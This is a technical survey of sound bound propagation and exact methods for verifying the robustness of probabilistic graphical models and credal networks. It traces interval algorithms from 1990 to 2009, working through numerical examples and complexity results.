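# Bound propagation and exact solvers for verifying the robustness of probabilistic models

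## Probabilistic models, robustness questions and sound bounds

A probabilistic model assigns a probability to each possible outcome of an uncertain situation. The numbers in the model usually come from limited data or expert judgement, and the inputs it receives in use rarely match the ones its designers tried. A model is robust if its answer stays acceptable under every change to those numbers or inputs that its users allow. Robustness verification tries to prove this mathematically. Sampling cannot prove it, because there are usually infinitely many allowed changes and a sample checks only finitely many of them.

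Two families of methods can supply a sound bound. Bound propagation carries a range of possible values, instead of a single value, through each step of the model's calculation. It is fast, but the final range may be too wide to settle the question. Exact search divides the problem into cases and decides every one, which can take impractically long.

### Graphical models and marginal probabilities

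A joint distribution over n yes-or-no variables has 2^n entries, one for each combination of values, so nobody can write it out for a model of even moderate size. A graphical model gets round this by expressing the joint distribution as a product of local factors on a graph, each involving only a few variables. In a Bayesian network, the directed kind, arrows run into each variable from its parents. The factor for a variable is a table of its probabilities, with one row for each combination of its parents' values. The probability of a complete outcome is the product of one entry from each table:

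P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of vₙ)

A Markov network has undirected edges, and its factors are tables of non-negative weights over groups of neighbouring variables. The weights need not be probabilities, so their product must be divided by its total over all outcomes to give a distribution.

Users of a model mostly want a marginal probability, the probability of an event after summing over all variables it does not mention. Take an alarm that catches 90% of mechanical faults and 40% of electrical ones, in a plant where a share a of the faults is mechanical. The Bayesian network has two variables, the type of fault and whether the alarm goes off, with an arrow from one to the other. If e is the event that the alarm catches a fault, then

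P(e) = 0.9a + 0.4(1 − a)

and with a = 0.4 the alarm catches 60% of faults. The sum here has two terms. In a large network it can have exponentially many, and practical algorithms save work by moving sums inside products. Cabañas and Antonucci (2021), in *CREPO*, describe the standard version, variable elimination. With the best order of summation, its cost is exponential in the treewidth of the graph (a measure of how far the graph is from being a tree) and not in the number of variables.

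### Robustness as an optimisation problem

Suppose the plant's records show only that a lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and the operator requires the alarm to catch more than half of all faults. Checking this requirement means finding the smallest value of P(e) over the interval and comparing it with 0.5. In general, answering a robustness question means finding the minimum or maximum probability of an event over a set C of allowed models or inputs and comparing it with a threshold.

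Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits*, pose the question for credal networks, which are Bayesian networks whose local distributions are known only to lie in given sets, called credal sets. Their example is a fictional disease with three strains, of which only the third is severe. A rule gives an expensive treatment to patients whose test result and symptoms agree. The severe strain accounts for at most 10% of patients. Its carriers test positive half the time, and between 40% and 80% of them show symptoms. The goal is to find the maximum probability that a patient has the severe strain and goes untreated. For carriers of this strain, the test is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it disagrees with the symptoms half the time, whatever the symptom rate. The true maximum is therefore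 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

The set C in this example has a convenient shape because each row of each table can take any value in its own credal set, whatever the values of the other rows. Other *robust* models often use the same assumption. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) adopts it for automata that move between states at random with imprecise probabilities. A typical requirement there is that a message arrives with probability at least 0.7 for all parameter values in a region. When each free number can take any value in its own interval, whatever the values of the others, the allowed set is a box, the many-dimensional version of a rectangle.

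The plant and disease examples vary a model's parameters, but its input can vary too. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas et al., 2025) considers two neural networks that read the same dashcam image. One detects red lights and cars ahead, and the other chooses between braking and accelerating. A logical component then computes the probability that the car obeys its rules, such as braking at a red light. An image counts as robust if this probability stays above 0.5 for every altered image within a distance ε of the original. The arithmetic can be the same as when parameters vary. If a neural network estimated *a* from a vibration recording, and noise could move the estimate anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5, the alarm's P(e) would cover the same range as before.

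When inputs or weights are random, the question becomes whether a property holds with high enough probability, rather than in every case. *BaB-prob* (2025), for instance, adds Gaussian noise to a correctly classified input and checks whether a network keeps the desired margin with probability at least η. The network may miss the margin for some noise values if they are rare enough. The same kind of question arises for a network whose weights each have a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. In the plant, let a be uniformly distributed on [0.3, 0.5]. The requirement that P(e) exceed 0.6 holds when a is above 0.4, so it fails in the worst case but holds with probability one half. A worst-case guarantee requires only the limits of a, not its distribution.

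### Which bounds prove and which refute

An outer bound is an interval certain to contain the true range of the answer. If the lower end of an outer bound on P(e) is above 0.5, then P(e) is proved to be above 0.5 in every allowed case. An inner bound is an interval contained in the true range, usually found by computing the answer for particular allowed cases. Trying a = 0.35 and a = 0.45 gives 0.575 and 0.625, so [0.575, 0.625] is an inner bound for the alarm. Both numbers are above 0.5, but this doesn't prove that P(e) stays above 0.5 for values of a that nobody tried. An inner bound can still refute a stricter requirement. If the operator had asked for more than 60%, the case a = 0.35 alone would show that the alarm falls short.

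An outer bound refutes robustness only when it lies entirely on the wrong side of the threshold, in which case every allowed model fails. If it straddles the threshold, the result is inconclusive. Outer and inner bounds are useful together because the true minimum lies between their lower ends, and the distance between those ends limits the error of either bound.

A method is sound if it never declares a model robust when it is not. A program that always answered "unknown" would be sound, so soundness alone does not make a method useful. A method is complete if, given enough time, it decides every case. Manginas and colleagues use these terms to distinguish two kinds of neural network verifier. Solver-based verifiers encode the problem exactly and use a general-purpose solver. They are sound and complete but do not scale to large networks. Relaxation-based verifiers give up completeness for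 speed. A complete method may still need more time than is available. The experiments in *BaB-prob* measure even sound and complete methods by the fraction of instances they decide within a time limit, and a timeout is no more useful to the user than an answer of "unknown".

A relaxation is an easier problem obtained by dropping or loosening constraints. This can add candidate solutions but removes none, so the minimum cannot rise and the maximum cannot fall. The relaxed optimum is therefore an outer bound on the original optimum. A common relaxation replaces the true set of possibilities with a box around it. For example, when a neural network computes several outputs from the same image, those outputs do not vary independently, but a verifier may treat them as if they did. The verifier remains sound, but even an exact search over the box yields only an outer bound for the whole system.

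### Interval arithmetic and repeated variables

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to get outer bounds. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. The difference [p, q] − [r, s] is [p − s, q − r]. The product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of the ends. For probabilities, which are never negative, these are the product of the lower ends and the product of the upper ends. Each rule returns an interval that contains every result obtainable from values in the starting intervals. The bounds are therefore sound for a formula of any length, because if the inputs lie in their intervals, so do every intermediate result and the final answer.

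For the alarm, a lies in [0.3, 0.5] and 1 − a in [0.5, 0.7], so 0.9a lies in [0.27, 0.45] and 0.4(1 − a) in [0.20, 0.28]. Adding these intervals gives [0.47, 0.73]. The lower end is below 0.5, so the attempted proof fails.

The alarm does meet the requirement, though. Collecting terms gives P(e) = 0.4 + 0.5a, whose exact range over the interval is [0.55, 0.65]. The loose figure of 0.47 came from pairing a mechanical share of 0.3 with an electrical share of 0.5, which leaves a fifth of the faults belonging to neither type. *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020) describes the cause, known as the dependency problem, in which interval arithmetic treats repeated occurrences of one variable as distinct variables. *Using Gradual Numbers to Analyze Non-Monotonic Functions of Fuzzy Intervals* (2007) gives a starker example.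 For x between 0 and 1, the expression x − x is always zero, but interval subtraction returns [−1, 1].

Ramon Moore proved in 1966 that interval arithmetic returns the exact range of a function if the function is continuous over the box and every variable occurs at most once in its formula. For example, 0.9a + 0.4(1 − a) does not meet this condition because a occurs twice, but it can be rewritten as the equivalent 0.4 + 0.5a, which does. In a large Bayesian network, however, the same table entry typically appears in many terms of the sum, and there is no general way to rewrite the formula so that each entry appears only once.

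Splitting is the more widely applicable remedy. As the box shrinks to a point, the interval result converges to the exact range, a property stated in *A Dataset of Nonlinear Equations for Subdivision* (2026). Cutting the alarm's interval at 0.4 gives two smaller problems:

| Values of a | Interval result for P(e) | Exact range |
|---|---|---|
| [0.3, 0.5] | [0.47, 0.73] | [0.55, 0.65] |
| [0.3, 0.4] | [0.51, 0.64] | [0.55, 0.60] |
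| [0.4, 0.5] | [0.56, 0.69] | [0.60, 0.65] |

The lower bounds on the two halves are 0.51 and 0.56. Both exceed 0.5, and every allowed a falls in one of the halves, so the requirement is proved. This is a small example of branch-and-bound, which splits a problem into cases, bounds each one, and discards those that the bounds settle. For this formula, the lower bound is too low by exactly 0.4 times the width of the piece, so halving a piece halves its error.

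The number of splits a proof needs depends on how close the true minimum is to the threshold. If the requirement is more than 0.54, the piece [0.4, 0.5] passes immediately, but the piece at the low end needs three more cuts before all its parts pass. If the requirement is *at least* 0.55, which the alarm also meets, splitting never finishes, because the piece that begins at a = 0.3 always has a computed lower bound slightly below 0.55, however narrow it becomes. A complete method must therefore also be able to compute the exact minimum.

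In the alarm example, the only extra information needed is that the two shares sum to one. Suppose the mechanical share lies in [0.3, 0.5] and the electrical share in [0.5, 0.7]. Their lower ends account for 0.8 of the faults. P(e) is smallest when the remaining 0.2 goes to the electrical share, where the alarm does worse, giving 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.55. It is largest when the 0.2 goes to the mechanical share, giving 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65. This range is exact and needs no splitting. The same procedure works for a variable with any number of values, starting every share at its lower end and raising the share of the least favourable value to its upper limit, then the next, until the shares sum to one.

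Even when every row sums to one, a bound can be loose because the same parameter appears more than once in the calculation. In the disease example, Wijk and colleagues enforce the row sums and compute an upper bound of 0.07 on the probability of a severe case going untreated, but the true maximum is 0.05. Their calculation uses the symptom rate of the severe strain twice, once for patients who test positive and once for those who test negative. A low rate of 0.4 leaves more of the positives untreated, and a high rate of 0.8 leaves more of the negatives untreated. The relaxed problem allows both rates at once, which gives 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.07. The bound is still valid, and it is tight enough to prove that the risk stays below, say, 0.08.

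### Extremes at the corners of a box

For marginal probabilities, the exact answer over a box can be found by checking finitely many of its infinitely many points, because a marginal probability is a multilinear polynomial, which means it is linear in each free parameter separately. Each term of the sum takes one entry from each table, so no parameter is multiplied by itself.

From any point in the box, we can vary one parameter and hold the others fixed. The function is then linear in that parameter, so it attains its maximum over the parameter's interval at one of the two ends. Moving the parameter to that end cannot lower the value. Doing the same for each parameter in turn leads to a corner of the box, where every parameter is at its lower or upper limit and the value is at least as high as at the starting point. Some corner therefore attains the maximum, and by the same reasoning some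 corner attains the minimum. The alarm has one parameter and hence two corners, a = 0.3 and a = 0.5, where P(e) is 0.55 and 0.65.

A requirement on a conditional probability can be handled the same way. When P(e) is positive, P(q | e) > γ is equivalent to P(q, e) − γP(e) > 0, and the left-hand side is again linear in each parameter. For variables with three or more values, the allowed set is no longer a box because the entries in a row must sum to one, so the vertices of the local credal sets replace the corners. Cabañas and Antonucci point out that working only with vertices may still not prevent an exponential blow-up, because the algorithm has to combine the vertices of different tables.

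With n parameters a box has 2^n corners. Twenty parameters give about a million, which a computer handles easily, but seventy give about 10^21. If the probability always rises with a given parameter, the search can fix that parameter at one end and halve the number of corners. The difficulty comes from parameters whose effect depends on others. Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024), in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, give an example from a different use of the same mathematics, a score for how much a feature of the input contributes to a classifier's decision. For one small classifier the score is

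(1/6) · z · (3x + 3y − 4xy)

where x, y and z are the probabilities of three features. The effect of raising x has the sign of 3 − 4y, so a larger x raises the score when y is below 3/4 and lowers it when y is above. With y fixed at 1, x in [1/3, 1/2] and z in [1/3, 2/3], the maximum of 8/27 lies at the *lowest* x and the highest z. Nobody can choose the right end for x without knowing y, and in a polynomial with many such interactions the choices become entangled.

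### How hard the exact problem is

Four complexity classes make this difficulty precise. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. #P contains the functions that count such certificates. PP contains the questions of whether more than half of all candidate certificates pass the check. NP^PP contains the questions that an NP procedure could settle if it received instant answers to PP questions. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

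Computing a marginal probability in a Bayesian network is #P-complete in the worst case, even when every parameter is known exactly. Deciding whether the probability exceeds a threshold is PP-complete, as Cozman and Mauá (2016) recount in *The Complexity of Bayesian Networks Specified by Propositional and Relational Languages*. The search over corners is a separate difficulty. Cifuentes and colleagues prove that deciding whether the multilinear polynomial reaches a given value somewhere in a box is NP-complete, even when the polynomial is written out in full. The certificate is a single corner, so in practice one bad corner is enough to disprove robustness, while a proof of robustness has to account for every corner.

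When the input is a network rather than a polynomial, the two difficulties combine. *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012) establishes that inference in credal networks with separately varying credal sets is NP^PP-complete. A construction in *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (2013) shows where the hardness comes from. It starts from the problem of deciding whether some setting of a logical formula's first k variables makes the formula true for a majority of settings of the rest. The first k variables become root nodes whose probabilities may lie anywhere in [0, 1], the rest become fair coins, and the remaining nodes evaluate the formula. At a corner, every root has probability 0 or 1 of being true, so each corner corresponds to a setting of the first k variables, and the marginal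 probability that the formula holds is the share of settings of the other variables that satisfy it. The maximum of this probability exceeds one half exactly when the answer to the original problem is yes.

Manginas and colleagues similarly find that bounding the probability of a logical formula is NP^#P-hard when its variables have interval probabilities. They also describe how to split the computation into two steps. The first step, which is #P-hard, compiles the formula into an arithmetic circuit, a graph of additions and multiplications that computes the probability. This is done once, and each new input then requires solving only an NP problem.

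This kind of hardness concerns worst cases, and it no longer supports the common shorthand that NP-hard problems need exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment satisfies a logical formula with three variables per clause. The hypothesis held that any algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c > 0. In the Computational Complexity blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports that the new algorithm beats this rate and also counts the solutions. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store, so it does not help with verifying models.

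Each way of picking one entry from every row of an n × n table of numbers, with no column used twice, gives a product of n entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. In November 2026 Anthropic proved that the size of any circuit of additions and multiplications for the permanent must grow faster than every polynomial in n, a result that Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Whether NP problems have polynomial-time algorithms is still unknown. The permanent is also the normalising total of a Markov network that has one variable per row, whose value is the chosen column. The network uses the table's entries as weights and has a factor for each pair of rows that forbids equal columns. Therefore, no compiler can turn every Markov network into a circuit of polynomial size that computes this total from the weights.

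## Interval bounds on marginal probabilities, 1990 to 2009

The exact range of a marginal probability over a credal network is hard to compute, so from about 1990 researchers developed methods that quickly find an outer bound on it. Most of these methods propagate intervals through the steps of an ordinary inference algorithm. Their accuracy depends on how much information about the allowed models each step preserves.

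### Credal sets and the strong extension

A credal set is usually convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. For a yes-or-no variable, it is an interval of values for one probability, and its two corners are the endpoints. For a variable with three values, it is typically a polygon.

Choosing one distribution from every credal set in a credal network gives an ordinary Bayesian network. Cozman and Mauá (2020), in *Credal Networks*, call the collection of all such joint distributions the complete extension. This collection is generally not convex, and adding all weighted averages of its members gives the strong extension. The corners of the strong extension are the joint distributions obtained by choosing one corner of every local credal set, in every combination. Lower and upper probabilities always occur at such corners, so the complete and strong extensions give the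 same bounds.

*Logical Credal Networks* (Qian, Marinescu and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example with two independent statements, each true with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. Across the four combinations of endpoints, the probability that exactly one statement is true is 0.42 when both probabilities are at the same endpoint and 0.58 when they are at opposite endpoints, so the exact range is [0.42, 0.58]. Averaging the two models with equal endpoints produces a distribution in which each statement has probability 0.5 but both are true with probability 0.29, not the 0.25 that independence would require. This average therefore belongs to the strong extension but not the complete one. It doesn't widen the range, because the probability that exactly one statement is true is still 0.42.

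Without the assumption of independence, the range would be [0, 1], since the two statements might always agree or always differ. *A Review of Propagation Algorithms for Imprecise Probabilities* (Cano and Moral, 1999) covers methods for both cases. The local rules that researchers had proposed for the case without independence gave correct bounds, but most did not guarantee the tightest ones.

The number of combinations of corners grows very quickly. Da Rocha, Cozman and de Campos (2003), in *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities*, consider a network of three variables, two of which are parents of the third. Each variable has four values and each credal set has four corners. There are 18 credal sets, one for each parent and 16 for the rows of the child's table, so there are 4^18 (about 69 billion) combinations.

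### Fertig and Breese's lower bounds

Fertig and Breese (1990), in *Interval Influence Diagrams*, used a simpler kind of credal set that needs only one number per table entry. An influence diagram is a Bayesian network that may also contain decisions and payoffs. In the interval version, each entry is a lower bound, b, on a probability. The lower bounds in a row sum to at most one, and the remaining probability can go to any value in the row. The upper bound, U, on a value's probability is therefore one minus the sum of the other values' lower bounds, and all intervals in the row have the same width.

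The basic operation removes a variable Y by summing over it. If Y is the only parent of X, the new lower bound on X = x is

b(x) = b(x | y*) · U(y*) + Σ b(x | y) · b(y)

where the sum runs over all values y other than y*, the value of Y for which b(x | y) is smallest. In other words, all the free probability goes to the value of Y that is least favourable to x.

In Fertig and Breese's example, Y has three values with lower bounds 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, which leaves 0.3 unassigned. The first value of X, x₁, has lower bounds 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 under the three values of Y. Assigning the remaining 0.3 to the third value of Y, where the bound for x₁ is smallest, gives x₁ a lower bound of 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.13. The same calculation gives lower bounds of 0.07 and 0.41 for the other two values of X. The upper bound for each value of X is 1 minus the lower bounds of the other two, so the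 upper bounds are 0.52, 0.46 and 0.80.

All three lower bounds are exact, but two of the upper bounds are too high. The probability of x₂ can be at most 0.43, which occurs when the free probability is assigned to the first value of Y, and the probability of x₃ can be at most 0.77. The format cannot express these tighter limits because it has no separate upper bounds. Fertig and Breese prove that their result is the smallest set defined by independent lower bounds that contains every distribution the operation can produce. But the theorem covers only one operation, and the excess accumulates when an inference needs several. Fertig and Breese consider this accumulation a more serious problem than the amount of computation.

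Intervals can narrow from one step to the next. When both variables are binary and the table for X is exact, removing Y multiplies the width of the interval by the difference between the two conditional probabilities of X. This is why the exact range for the plant's alarm was half as wide as the interval for the share of mechanical faults.

A second operation, arc reversal, applies Bayes' rule. To find the lowest probability of y given x, it sets y's contribution to its minimum and makes the contributions of the competing values as large as possible. In the example, observing x₁ widens the interval for the first value of Y from [0.2, 0.5] to about [0.20, 0.88].

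Removal takes the same number of arithmetic operations as with single numbers, and reversal takes more, by a factor of roughly the number of values of Y. Breese and Fertig extended the approach to diagrams with decisions in *Decision Making with Interval Influence Diagrams* (1990). The order of the removals and reversals matters a great deal, but Andrade and Sick point out in *Lower Bound Bayesian Networks* (2009) that finding the best order is intractable in general, even on polytrees, and that the best guaranteed limit on the method's computation is exponential in the number of variables.

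### Tessem's A/R algorithm

On a polytree, Judea Pearl's belief propagation avoids the problem of order. Cutting any edge of a polytree splits it into two separate parts, so a single message along the edge can summarise everything that one part contributes to the other. A variable X receives a message π from each parent, which contains the probabilities of the parent's values given the evidence on that side. From each child it receives a message λ, which contains the likelihood of the evidence beyond that child for each value of X. The algorithm combines them as follows:

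π(x) = Σ P(x | y₁, …, yₖ) · π(y₁) · … · π(yₖ)

P(x | evidence) is proportional to π(x) · λ(x)

The sum runs over all combinations of the parents' values, and λ(x) is the product of the children's messages.

Tessem's A/R algorithm of 1992 sends the same messages with intervals in place of numbers. As da Rocha and colleagues describe it, the algorithm first replaces every credal set by an interval for each value, running from the smallest to the largest probability that the value has anywhere in the set. It then finds the lower end of π(x) in four steps:

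1. Multiply the intervals in the parents' messages to get an interval for each combination of parent values.
2. Sort the combinations by the lower end of P(x | combination), smallest first.
3. Raise the combinations from the lower ends of their intervals in this order until the total reaches one, as with the shares of faults in the plant example.
4. Weight the lower ends of P(x | combination) by these probabilities and add them up.

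For the upper end, the algorithm uses the upper ends of P(x | combination) and assigns the probability in the opposite order.

Direct multiplication gives the intervals for λ, and the results need normalising because probabilities must sum to one. Two operations, annihilation and reinforcement, do this and give the algorithm its name. A value's share is smallest when as much probability as possible goes to the competing values with the largest weights, and largest when it goes to those with the smallest weights. Both operations therefore start by sorting. Andrade and Sick note that annihilation sorts in descending order and reinforcement in ascending order.

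A small example shows how much the multiplication in step 1 can loosen the bounds. Suppose a warning light comes on with probability 0.9 when two independent sensors agree and 0.1 when they disagree. Each sensor reads high with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, so step 1 gives each of the four combinations of readings the interval [0.16, 0.36]. The lower ends sum to 0.64. To minimize the probability that the light comes on, the remaining 0.36 goes to the two combinations in which the sensors disagree, which brings their total to 0.68. The lower bound is then 0.9 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.356, and by symmetry the upper bound is 0.644.

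The exact range is [0.484, 0.516], a ninth as wide. Two independent sensors with these probabilities agree between 48% and 52% of the time, so they cannot disagree 68% of the time. The four intervals permit that rate because they don't reflect that the four products all depend on the same two probabilities.

The bounds are outer, which follows by induction along the messages. Replacing the credal sets with intervals at the start only enlarges them. If every incoming interval contains every value that the exact message could take for some allowed choice of tables, then the interval products contain all the true products. Step 3 therefore solves a relaxation of the exact problem, and the lower end of π(x) is at or below the true one. The same reasoning applies to the other steps. A similar argument later justified interval propagation through the layers of neural networks.

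### The 2U algorithm and graphs with loops

Fagiuoli and Zaffalon's 2U algorithm (1998) finds the exact range in polynomial time on polytrees whose variables are all binary, if the number of parents per variable is bounded. It also sends intervals, but two properties of these networks keep the result exact.

The first is that the credal set of a binary variable is already an interval. One number gives the probability of "yes", and the probability of "no" follows from it. The evidence below a variable also reduces to one number, the ratio Λ between its likelihood under "yes" and under "no". If π is the probability of "yes" according to the part of the network above, then

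P(yes | evidence) = πΛ / (πΛ + 1 − π)

This increases with both π and Λ, so it is smallest at the lower ends of both intervals and largest at the upper ends.

The other property is that, in a polytree, the messages that reach a variable from different neighbours depend on different tables, so each can be at the worst end of its interval without restricting the others. Since π is linear in each parent's probability separately, its extremes can be found by trying only the ends of the parents' intervals. With m parents there are 2^m combinations of ends, and each requires a sum over the 2^m rows of the table. The number of operations per variable is therefore proportional to 4^m, the figure given in *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments*. For the warning light, trying the four combinations gives exactly [0.484, 0.516].

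When variables have three or more values, intervals alone no longer determine which probabilities can occur together, and exact inference becomes NP-hard even on polytrees.

On a graph with loops, the computed interval may be neither an outer nor an inner bound, which is a worse problem than looseness. Suppose that both sensors copy the same fair coin. They always agree, so the light comes on with probability 0.9. The sensors' messages contain only each sensor's probability of reading high, which is 0.5, and the algorithm combines them as if the sensors were independent. It returns 0.5, an interval of zero width that excludes the true answer.

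*Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks*, which first appeared in 2004, introduced two ways of using 2U on such graphs. One of them, loopy 2U (L2U), updates the messages repeatedly until they stop changing. In tests, it converged after four rounds on a layered network of 20 variables. On a binary version of the Alarm network, a 37-variable model for monitoring patients in intensive care, it took nine rounds and less than a second. The mean square error was 1.3% on both. The paper did not analyze when L2U converges, and good average accuracy is not enough to make an interval usable in a proof.

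The other method, iterated partial evaluation (IPE), does guarantee an outer bound. It cuts enough edges to turn the graph into a polytree, then runs 2U on the polytree while allowing for any effect the cut edges might have had. Each choice of cuts gives an interval that contains the exact range, so the intersection of the intervals from many choices contains it too. With 100 choices of cuts, the mean square error was 5% on the layered network and 7.2% on the Alarm network, several times that of L2U.

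### A/R+: keeping the corners within each step

For polytrees with more than two values per variable, da Rocha and colleagues improved the step at which A/R loses the most precision. Their algorithm, A/R+, still sends intervals between variables. To combine messages from several parents, it first converts each message into the largest credal set that fits the intervals. It then removes one parent at a time, combining every corner of the parent's set with every corner of the sets in the child's table and discarding points that are not corners of the result. Finally, it reduces the result to intervals and sends them on. For the warning light, A/R+ checks the same four combinations as 2U and returns the exact range.

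Da Rocha and colleagues prove that every A/R+ interval lies inside the corresponding A/R interval and contains the exact one. It lies inside the A/R interval because A/R+ uses only products of distributions that fit the messages, and the interval products contain all of these. It contains the exact interval because each conversion to intervals can only enlarge a set.

The difference was measured on random credal networks that all had the same polytree as their graph. The errors below are relative errors in the upper probability of one event.

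| Values per variable | Corners per credal set | Networks | Mean error of A/R | Mean error of A/R+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 30 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 3 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 0.27 | 0.04 |

The samples are small. Andrade and Sick later repeated the middle setting with their own method and used 200 networks, because averages over 15 varied considerably between trials. Still, sampling variation is unlikely to explain such a large improvement, which also appeared on nine other random polytrees of 20 variables.

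For another event in the same graph, with 100 networks per setting, the average interval length fell only from 0.47 to 0.39 in the first setting and from 0.61 to 0.56 in the second. Length is a poor measure of error here because even the exact interval has some width. To see how close A/R+ came to the exact interval without computing it, da Rocha and colleagues also found inner bounds by local search. The distance between inner and outer bounds was usually about ten times smaller with A/R+ than with A/R. They then used A/R+ in a branch-and-bound search for exact answers.

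The drawback of A/R+ is the number of corners it has to handle. Algorithms that discard redundant points become impractical beyond four or five dimensions, and a variable with many parents can produce an unmanageable number of combinations. A/R+ limits this number and uses Tessem's method for any step that would exceed the limit. The result is still an outer bound, but those steps are no tighter than in Tessem's method.

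A successor to A/R+, called A/R++, also sends bounds on events that cover several values of a variable, such as "the first or second value". Its intervals are never wider than A/R+'s, and it can run on graphs with loops. *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks* reports average errors of 2.9%, 10.4% and 13.4% for densely connected ten-variable networks with two, three and four values per variable. On networks with the Alarm network's structure, the error was 5.6% with two values and 22.3% with three.

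### Leisink and Kappen's bound propagation

Bounds are also useful when every number in the model is known, because the sum over all outcomes may still be too large to compute. Leisink and Kappen (2003), in *Bound Propagation*, give an algorithm for this case that works on both Markov and Bayesian networks. (Their title is also the general name for methods of this kind.)

The algorithm selects a small cluster of variables and a separator, a set of surrounding variables that cuts the cluster off from the rest of the network. Once the state s of the separator is known, the probability of a cluster state c no longer depends on anything outside, and P(c | s) is easy to compute. The distribution of the separator itself is unknown. The algorithm lets a distribution q stand for it and solves

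maximise Σ P(c | s) · q(s)

where the sum runs over all separator states, every q(s) is at least zero, and the q(s) sum to one. This is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, for which fast solvers exist. Minimising the same sum gives the lower bound.

On its own, this program only finds the largest and smallest values of P(c | s). It becomes useful when earlier rounds have bounded the probabilities of some of the separator variables. Each such bound limits a sum of the q(s), so it adds a linear constraint. Suppose a variable is "on" with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 when none, one or both of its two neighbours are on. If nothing is known about the neighbours, its probability lies in [0.1, 0.9]. If earlier rounds have placed each neighbour's probability of being on between 0.4 and 0.6, the program narrows this to [0.42, 0.58]. The algorithm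 then uses the new bound as a constraint for other clusters and repeats the process until no bound improves by more than 1% in a round.

The bounds are sound because the true distribution of the separator satisfies all the constraints, which makes the program a relaxation.

Bounds on single neighbours do not always help. If the variable, like the warning light, depended on whether its neighbours agree, the program would still return [0.1, 0.9]. The rest of the network may link the neighbours, so two that are each on half the time might always agree or always disagree. Only a bound on the pair's joint distribution can exclude these cases, which is one reason larger clusters give better results.

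Leisink and Kappen tested the algorithm on five networks, using a 1 GHz processor:

| Network | Variables | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ring | 200 | a few seconds | tight for most variables, weak where neighbours strongly favoured opposite values |
| Alarm | 37 | about 6 minutes | from nearly exact to poor |
| Square grid | 1,600 | about 71 minutes | width below 0.1 for more than 75% of variables |
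| Two layers of 20 | 40 | 37 seconds | width below one third for all but two variables |
| Two layers of 1,000 | 2,000 | about 75 minutes | very tight for most variables |

On the ring, clusters of two or three variables improved the weak bounds. On the grid, an exact algorithm would have needed to store at least 2^41 numbers, while the computation needed for bound propagation grows only in proportion to the number of variables. On the Alarm network, the results were poor in a densely connected part, where variables had several values and many table entries were close to zero or one. The method is unsuitable for networks in which most variables are connected to each other, because they have too many separator states.

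The grid also had isolated regions of loose bounds that Leisink and Kappen could not explain. They found no connection with the strength of the links or with conflicts between neighbouring links. A user had to run the algorithm to find out whether its bounds were tight enough.

### One model or a set of models

Intervals from Leisink and Kappen's algorithm and from A/R mean different things. Leisink and Kappen's algorithm bounds a marginal probability in a fixed model, where the exact answer is a single number. The interval has width only because the computation is incomplete, and it would shrink to zero width with large enough clusters. A/R works on credal networks, where the exact answer is itself an interval. If that interval is [0.42, 0.58], no amount of computation can make a sound outer bound narrower than 0.16.

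A tight bound on a fixed model therefore proves that the probability exceeds a threshold for only one setting of the parameters. It does not establish robustness, because a small change to a table could invalidate it. Extending the linear program to a set of models would require the largest value of P(c | s) over all allowed tables when maximising, and the smallest when minimising. The earlier bounds would also have to hold for the whole set.

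### Lower-bound Bayesian networks

Andrade and Sick turned the problem for a set of models into inference in one fixed model. Like Fertig and Breese, they start from lower bounds on the table entries. They add an extra state, N, to each variable and give it the probability left over after the lower bounds are assigned, so each row of the new tables sums to one. If a parent is in state N, its real value could be anything, so the entry for the child is the smallest lower bound over all the parent's real values. The result is an ordinary Bayesian network that any standard software can handle.

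Their example is a chain of three binary variables, E, F and G. The lower bounds for the two values of E are 0.6 and 0.2, so N gets the remaining 0.2. The first value of F has lower bounds of 0.4 and 0.3 under the two values of E, and N takes the smaller, 0.3. The lower bound for the first value of F is therefore 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. The same method gives lower bounds of 0.752 for the first value of G and 0.136 for the second, so the probability of the first value lies between 0.752 and 1 − 0.136 = 0.864.

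Summing over a variable in this network is equivalent to Fertig and Breese's removal operation, because the free probability is always assigned to the least favourable case. The bounds therefore always contain the exact interval. They equal it on trees of binary variables, but can be loose when a variable has several parents. For the warning light, the extended network gives [0.356, 0.644], the same interval as A/R.

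Andrade and Sick prove the method's guarantee only for predictions, a restriction the other methods do not have. In a prediction, every observed variable is an ancestor of the queried variable, and the observed variables' own ancestors are all observed too. Reasoning from effects back to causes would need separate bounds on a numerator and a denominator, which they leave to future work.

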